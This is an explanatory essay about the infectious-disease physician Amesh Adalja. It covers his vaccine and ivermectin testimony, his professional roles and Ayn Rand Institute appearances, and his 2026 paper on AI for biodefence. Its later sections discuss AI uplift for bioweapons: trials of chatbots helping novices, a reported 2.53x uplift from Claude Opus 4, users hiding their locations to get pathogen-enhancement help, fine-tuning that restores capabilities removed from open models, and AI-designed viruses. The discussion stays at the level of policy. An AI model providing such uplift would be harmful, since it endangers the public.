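At the House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing *Biosecurity for the Future* (2023), several members asked Adalja about vaccines. He called them a cornerstone of policy and explained that protection is a spectrum, so a vaccinated person may catch a new variant and still avoid severe disease. He called the refusal of COVID-19 vaccines a "self-inflicted wound" and the anti-vaccine movement "the voice of the Dark Ages that has gained access to internet technology". He wanted doctors to teach patients how to assess the evidence before false claims spread,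 instead of rebutting each claim afterwards. He also acknowledged that developing the next vaccine faster, perhaps in 100 days, would give the movement a new argument.

That language contrasts sharply with the patience he recommended in 2020 towards people who wanted to see their friends. He was talking about those who spread misinformation, but a hesitant patient might think he meant them too.

Five days later Adalja spoke to the Pennsylvania House Health Committee about a bill that would have changed the state medical board's authority over COVID-19 treatment. He spoke after Pierre Kory, an intensive care doctor, who said that 67 controlled trials supported ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, and that medical boards were threatening doctors who used it. Larger trials of ivermectin published from 2022 onward found no meaningful benefit.

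In his written statement, *COVID-19 Treatment Options* (Adalja, 2021), Adalja called off-label prescribing, the use of an approved drug for another purpose, "sacrosanct". He wrote that a doctor who was honestly unsure about a drug, prescribed it safely and still directed the patient to proven measures had no reason to fear an investigation. A doctor who steered a patient away from something effective and offered an unproven substitute, he said, needed sound medical reasons and in some cases was committing malpractice. According to the transcript published by the Pennsylvania General Assembly (2021), he added that federal treatment guidelines at the time recommended neither for nor against ivermectin. He opposed the bill because it rewrote the board's powers for one illness "that's in the headlines".

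He also told the committee that he had been at the Center since 2008, when he was still training in infectious disease. By that account, he arrived about three years before the 2011 staff list.

### Professional societies and the journal

At the same hearing, Kory had attacked the Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) for advising against using fluvoxamine, another repurposed drug, outside clinical trials. Adalja is a spokesperson for the IDSA, which represents specialists in his field and publishes treatment guidelines. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, he previously served on its public health and diagnostics committees and its precision medicine working group.

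He is a Fellow of the IDSA, the American College of Physicians and the American College of Emergency Physicians. These titles recognize professional standing, unlike his two training fellowships in Pittsburgh. He is also an associate editor of Health Security, a journal on the subjects the Center studies, and has contributed to the section on biological terrorism in UpToDate, a reference doctors use while treating patients.

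### Vaccine policy and measles from 2025

Reporters continued to seek Adalja's comments after the emergency ended. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Media Mentions* (2025) has roughly 180 entries for the Center's staff from January to November 2025, including a few duplicates, and Adalja features in about 100. The subjects include bird flu, norovirus, Chagas disease, the American withdrawal from the World Health Organization and how often to wash bed sheets. An entry may be a long interview or a single quoted sentence, so the total is a better measure of his availability to reporters than of his influence.

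Much of the listed coverage concerns vaccine policy. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had questioned vaccine safety for years, became health secretary in February 2025. In June he dismissed the panel that advises the CDC on vaccines, and ABC News interviewed Adalja under a headline quoting a doctor as saying the removal "undermines value of vaccines". Adalja also features in coverage of the government's cancellation of more than $700 million in funding for Moderna's bird flu vaccine, the replacement panel's vote in September to change COVID-19 guidance, and the CDC's new wording on vaccines and autism in November, which NBC News described as a change made "without evidence".

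A September opinion piece in MedPage Today featuring Adalja, "Risk-Based COVID Vaccination Gets It Right. Here's What RFK Jr. Gets Wrong," suggests that his criticism had limits. Risk-based vaccination concentrates on the people most likely to become seriously ill, such as the elderly, instead of urging a yearly dose on everyone. Britain and several other European countries already did this. A doctor can think the United States should do the same and still object to how Kennedy went about it, which would fit with what Adalja wrote in 2021 about the disease becoming manageable.

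Unlike COVID-19, measles can be eliminated from a country, because the virus has no animal reservoir and two doses of vaccine usually protect for life. Adalja discussed this contrast in a January 2022 podcast, which *After Omicron, Should We Be Aiming at 'Zero Covid'?* (Weaver, 2022) summarises. In 2025 he commented on the Texas measles outbreak, on an American case count that Politico called the largest in three decades, and on Canada's loss of its measles elimination status.

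### The Ayn Rand Institute

The January 2022 podcast came from the Ayn Rand Institute, which promotes the ideas of the novelist Ayn Rand, including her view that government exists only to protect individual rights. Adalja has been a guest several times. He joined the Institute's chief philosophy officer, Onkar Ghate, in June 2020, and the Institute also lists an episode in which he and Ben Bayer discussed the ethics of infectious disease and China's zero-COVID policy. He returned in December 2025 for *RFK Jr.'s Irrational Anti-Vaccine Policies*, where he discussed Kennedy, the hepatitis B and COVID-19 vaccines, and the causes of conspiracy thinking.

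The Ayn Rand Institute's 2020 episode *Discussing the New Laws Needed to Combat a Pandemic* dealt most directly with the role of government. It discussed Ghate's paper *A Pro-Freedom Approach to Infectious Disease*, which argues that government should test for severe infectious diseases, isolate carriers and trace their contacts. Beyond that, the paper argues, government should issue only voluntary guidance, and the law should remove its power to lock down a state or even a city. The episode's summary lists "why lockdowns are unjustifiable" among the topics but does not attribute that position to either guest. Ghate certainly held it, but Adalja's appearance with him does not establish that Adalja agreed.

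Adalja's writing overlaps with Ghate's in places. Adalja and his co-authors wrote in JAMA that rapid diagnosis and isolation were the most important ways to slow the epidemic, and by 2021 he wanted people to judge more of their own risks. But he and his co-authors also told political leaders to weigh the benefits of measures such as school closures against their harm to society. Ghate rejects that kind of balancing because, he argues, it lets officials decide which people's livelihoods to sacrifice for other people's lives.

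Adalja and Ghate also tend to argue from different premises. Ghate starts from individual rights. Adalja criticised California's ban on outdoor dining because, he said, it sent people indoors, where they were more likely to infect each other. In Harrisburg he spoke of "an intrusion of politics into medical decision making", which sounds closer to the Institute's language, but he was defending a state medical board's power to investigate doctors.

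## How Adalja came to write and speak about AI and biological risk

In June 2024, Adalja gave an hour-long lecture at an Ayn Rand Institute conference, *21st-Century Revolutions in Medicine, Health Sciences, and Biotechnology*. It covered AI-discovered antibiotics, along with pig-organ transplants, cell therapies for cancer, genetically modified mosquitoes and gene editing. In 2025 he commented on an AI tool for antibiotic discovery to Medscape, a news site for doctors. Both times he discussed AI as a way to find drugs, and his March 2026 paper on AI and biological threats is mostly about that too.

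In an early example of this method, a group at MIT in 2020 tested about 2,300 compounds against the bacterium E. coli, trained a model on the results, and used it to rank thousands of other compounds. One of the top candidates, an abandoned diabetes drug now called halicin, killed several drug-resistant bacteria and cured infected mice. The method finds promising molecules quickly, but turning one into a licensed drug still takes years of trials.

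Adalja remains enthusiastic about this kind of research. On June 29, 2026, in his newsletter *Tracking Zebra*, the successor to his old blog, he described AI-assisted work that had found prions with antimicrobial activity as "one of the more fascinating developments". Four days later, he attributed the shortage of new antibiotics mainly to the market. Patients take antibiotics for only days or weeks, and doctors rightly keep the best new ones in reserve, so a company that succeeds sells very little. AI might make discovery cheaper, but it wouldn't increase those sales. He counted 90 antibiotic candidates in development worldwide, compared with more than 2,500 for cancer. He wants the government to pay companies a subscription for access to new antibiotics, however few doses doctors use.

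### The March 2026 paper

In *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats* (2026), Adalja, Pannu and Inglesby asked why AI had not done more for biodefence. The short commentary, published in the journal Open Forum Infectious Diseases, reports no new experiments. Jaspreet Pannu, a colleague at the Center, had already published on the dangerous capabilities of biological AI models, which are trained on biological data such as genomes or protein structures, unlike general language models such as ChatGPT.

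The three start by arguing that the threat is too unpredictable for the way drug companies plan. A company developing a drug wants to know who will take it, how to measure whether it works, what regulators will ask for and how much it will sell. Nobody can forecast the size or place of the next outbreak, and an attack depends on what an unknown person decides to do. Federal programmes such as Project BioShield and BARDA take on some of the financial risk, but they can't remove that uncertainty. Adalja and Ravi had made a similar complaint in 2017.

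Researchers already use AI to design antibodies, screen millions of small molecules and schedule manufacturing. Adalja and his co-authors cite Paul Hudson, the former chief executive of the drug company Sanofi, who put the savings in preclinical discovery, the work before human trials, at 30 to 50 percent of the time and 25 to 50 percent of the cost. If a countermeasure took ten years to develop and three of those were preclinical, halving the preclinical stage would save eighteen months. The late stages, where Ravi and Adalja found that products tended to stall, would take as long as before.

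#### Why data matters more than model design

Adalja and colleagues argue that data, rather than model design, is one of the greatest obstacles to using AI here. A model for this work needs to learn from pathogen genomes and gene functions, protein structures, immune responses, reports from current outbreaks and the results of failed experiments. The failures matter because a model trained only on successful drugs has little basis for predicting which ones won't work.

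Much of this material exists, but no one can use it all together. Companies keep their results private. The NIH funds thousands of outside laboratories that store their data separately, and the Defense Department and the national laboratories hold some data that is sensitive or classified. Small biotechnology firms often lack access to the data or the computing systems to use it.

The argument is plausible, and AlphaFold, the best-known success of AI in biology, supports it. Google DeepMind trained the model to predict protein structures using about 170,000 structures that scientists had deposited over five decades in a single public database with common standards. Data on how human immune systems respond to dangerous pathogens are far less complete and consistent.

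The three draw their proposed remedies largely from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress. The commission recommended that the Energy Department build a single point of entry to biological datasets, that the government's standards institute set common formats, and that a network of automated laboratories produce new data in bulk. Adalja and his co-authors would base the system at national laboratories such as Livermore and Los Alamos, which each have powerful computers, secure facilities and biologists. They note that the Genesis Mission, a White House order of November 2025, requires the Energy Department to build an AI platform for federal scientific data, but they don't know whether biodefence will be a priority.

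They also point to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine funder that wants to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of a new threat. The coalition collects detailed data on whole viral families, as Adalja has long recommended, and such data suit AI well. A model trained on many paramyxoviruses is more likely to identify a useful vaccine target on a new one. But related viruses may still differ in the part that a vaccine or antibody targets. In July 2026 Adalja wrote that the licensed Ebola vaccine and antibodies, all designed around one species of the virus, gave no reliable protection against the species then spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

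#### The eight obstacles

The paper's full list is:

- data scattered among many institutions
- company datasets that outsiders can't use
- barriers to sharing between civilian, defence and intelligence agencies
- too little secure computing capacity
- few agreed ways of checking data and models, and so little trust in them
- no adequate regulatory route for evidence from computer simulations
- a shortage of trained people
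- dual-use risks, which arise when the same knowledge, data or tools can serve beneficial and harmful ends

The first three concern access to data. Adalja and his co-authors don't rank the eight or estimate what fixing them would cost and how much faster countermeasures would arrive, so an agency that could afford to fix only one or two would get little guidance on where to begin.

The list also leaves out money, apart from a general call for sustained investment. Adalja gave it far more weight in his July post on Ebola's viral family, where he wrote that "scientific capability is no longer the limiting factor" and blamed inconsistent political will and funding. The two positions are compatible, since poor data may limit how much AI can help a drug developer even though a lack of buyers limits how many drugs are finished. Solving all eight problems could therefore still leave the government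 with more promising but unfinished products.

#### The Animal Rule

The Animal Rule lets the FDA accept animal evidence that a countermeasure works. Animal studies are slow and expensive, and animals often respond differently from humans. Adalja and colleagues hope that computer simulations of the immune system, along with AI analysis of human cells grown on small devices called organs-on-chips, could reduce the need for animals and perhaps eventually replace them. The FDA would first need standards for judging such evidence.

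Setting those standards will be hard because researchers need human cases to check whether a simulation predicts human disease correctly, and many of these diseases have very few. The Animal Rule exists for the same reason. Separately, the three criticize the poor clinical data from outbreaks of Nipah and bird flu, which often occur in remote places where collecting data is slow or dangerous. They suggest portable diagnostic tests and automatic sensors that could record patients' progress without a large field team. If those worked, they would also supply some of the human data needed to test the simulations.

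#### Restricting the most dangerous data

A system that makes pathogen data easier to use could also help someone who wants to cause harm. Some AI developers have therefore left viruses that infect humans out of their training data. Pannu and other colleagues reported in November 2025 that this protection is limited when anyone can download the model, because further training can partly restore the missing abilities.

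Adalja and his co-authors call the current efforts ad hoc. They propose that scientists identify the narrow subset of data most open to misuse, secure it, and let approved researchers work with it in a controlled setting. All other data would stay available. Their model is OpenSAFELY, which they describe as a system for genomic data, although it is best known for its work with English patient records. Researchers submit an analysis to run on those records and receive the results, but not the records themselves.

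The proposal is modest and leaves the most difficult decision to others, because the three give no test for which datasets to restrict. Restricting too many would slow the vaccine research that the rest of the paper is meant to help. The restrictions would achieve little if they covered too few datasets or if copies were already circulating.

### Adalja on AI-enabled bioweapons

Adalja has made no known public statement about how likely AI-enabled bioweapons are or whether other people exaggerate the danger, so the evidence does not support calling him a sceptic.

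Adalja published nine *Tracking Zebra* posts between June 27 and July 13, 2026, and none of them discusses the question. He may have addressed it on March 30, less than four weeks after the paper came out, when he talked for 95 minutes with Yaron Brook, a former executive director of the Ayn Rand Institute. The Yaron Brook Show's *Conversation with Dr. Amesh Adalja* (2026) was advertised as being about infectious diseases and risky health policies.

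Someone could argue from Adalja's posts that AI is a minor concern, because nature is the likeliest source of a pandemic and a determined group could not weaponise Ebola. On June 29 he wrote that the next pandemic virus would probably come from the common respiratory viruses. On July 8 he called influenza "*the* pandemic pathogen", a conclusion he said he had held for decades. On July 12 he recounted how Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had earlier sent members to Africa to collect Ebola samples and failed to make a weapon from them.

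Adalja does not draw that conclusion. He told the Aum story to explain why governments take biological weapons seriously, and he stressed that the attempt "was real and documented". In the same post he said that much of the research behind today's Ebola treatments was funded because of fear of such weapons. A doctor can also rank influenza first and still worry a good deal about attacks. Anyone arguing from Aum's failure would also have to answer the objection that the cult had no AI to help it.

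The March paper's case for restricting data makes sense only if a model trained on them could help somebody do harm, so all three authors accept at least that possibility. They don't estimate its probability or compare it with the risk from natural outbreaks. Because they wrote the paper together, readers also can't tell how much of the passage on misuse reflects Adalja's thinking rather than Pannu's earlier work.

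### The Center's position

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has been more explicit as an institution. Its *AIxBio* page describes "extraordinary benefits as well as serious risks" from combining AI with biotechnology. The benefits include faster development of medicines and vaccines, better diagnosis and earlier detection of outbreaks. The risks are high-consequence accidents and misuse. The page singles out large language models and biological design tools, and describes the worst potential harms as "extraordinarily important to govern".

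The March paper gives much more space to the benefits. This is weak evidence of any disagreement with the Center, because Inglesby, the Center's director, co-wrote the paper. The more likely reason is that the paper is about making countermeasures.

### The sceptical case and the evidence from 2026

People who doubt that AI adds much to the danger usually argue that attackers don't lack information, because much of biology is already public. The difficult part, they say, is the laboratory work, which depends on tacit knowledge, or skills that people learn by practice and can't easily write down. On this view, a chatbot offers little uplift, meaning that it improves a person's ability to do a harmful task only slightly more than existing tools such as web search do.

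The research organisation Active Site tested this in a laboratory in the summer of 2025 and published its results in February 2026. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of tasks representative of virus research, using either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have moderately hindered people or helped them a lot.

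This is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots could not turn a beginner into a virologist in a few weeks. It can't rule out a smaller effect, because only about four people in one group and five in the other completed the core tasks. AI models have also improved a great deal since then.

An earlier trial gave a more worrying result. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 had improved people's performance on tasks related to acquiring a bioweapon by a factor of 2.53, and tightened its safeguards as a result. Participants in that trial wrote plans and did no laboratory work. Someone who emphasises tacit knowledge would expect roughly this pattern, with a large effect on written plans and a small one on laboratory work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which came out of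 a meeting of specialists, also treats tacit knowledge as a reason uplift is hard to measure.

Neither trial settles what AI could do for people who already have training. Richard Moulange, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that focusing on novices overlooks people who have some skill but are not leading experts. This is a serious objection to the sceptical case, since someone who can already do the laboratory work may gain much more from advice than a novice would.

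The cases that Anthropic disclosed on September 10, 2026, involved people of roughly this kind. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research with possible weapons applications. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) noted that the users hid which countries they were in while asking for help enhancing pathogens or toxins.

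These cases may have innocent explanations. Anthropic does not offer Claude everywhere, so a scientist might hide a location to get access, and legitimate researchers sometimes study how pathogens become more dangerous. The cases don't show that Claude's answers would have worked, but they do show that trained people bring such questions to chatbots, which makes a trial of beginners less reassuring. Gounder was troubled that no law had required Anthropic to act. The company could also see what its users were asking, whereas nobody can monitor a model that people download and run on their own computers.

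#### AI-designed viruses

Biological AI models raise a different problem, because they can propose new designs as well as explain known ones. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used such models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages. They built and tested around 300 designs, and 16 worked. Several were more infectious than the natural virus used as the template, according to BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025). The results first appeared as a preprint in September 2025. They drew renewed attention in August 2026, when Pappas reported in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that research was moving faster than regulation.

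Bacteriophages infect bacteria, not people. The bacteriophage project is a clear case of dual-use research, since bacteriophages may become treatments for drug-resistant infections, a use Adalja has supported since 2017. It shows that a model can design a complete, working virus, which weakens any argument that AI can only repeat what is already in textbooks. But a bacteriophage has a very small genome and grows in bacteria that are easy to keep. Viruses that infect humans have to cope with human cells and an immune system, and designing one that also spreads well between people is a much harder problem. Skilled scientists on the project still had to build and test every design, and about 95 percent of the designs failed.

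Experts disagree about how much protection those difficulties provide. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's COVID-19 response, told Axios in *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) that it takes "a very small tweak" to turn a virus used for gene therapy into something much more harmful. Jha has since founded a company that aims to detect biological threats, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject. In Kaelber and Wiley's *The Real Risk of AI-Designed Viruses* (2026), Jason Kaelber, a structural virologist at Rutgers University, considers the danger real but not a threat to civilisation, and thinks much of the safety debate focuses on the wrong problems.

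Laboratory work is still a substantial barrier, but least so for people who already have laboratory skills. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for building several layers of defence before anyone proves that an AI-enabled weapon works. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* identifies where those defences could go, including AI models, the screening of synthetic DNA orders, and outbreak surveillance. Adalja already works on the last of these through his research on genomic surveillance.
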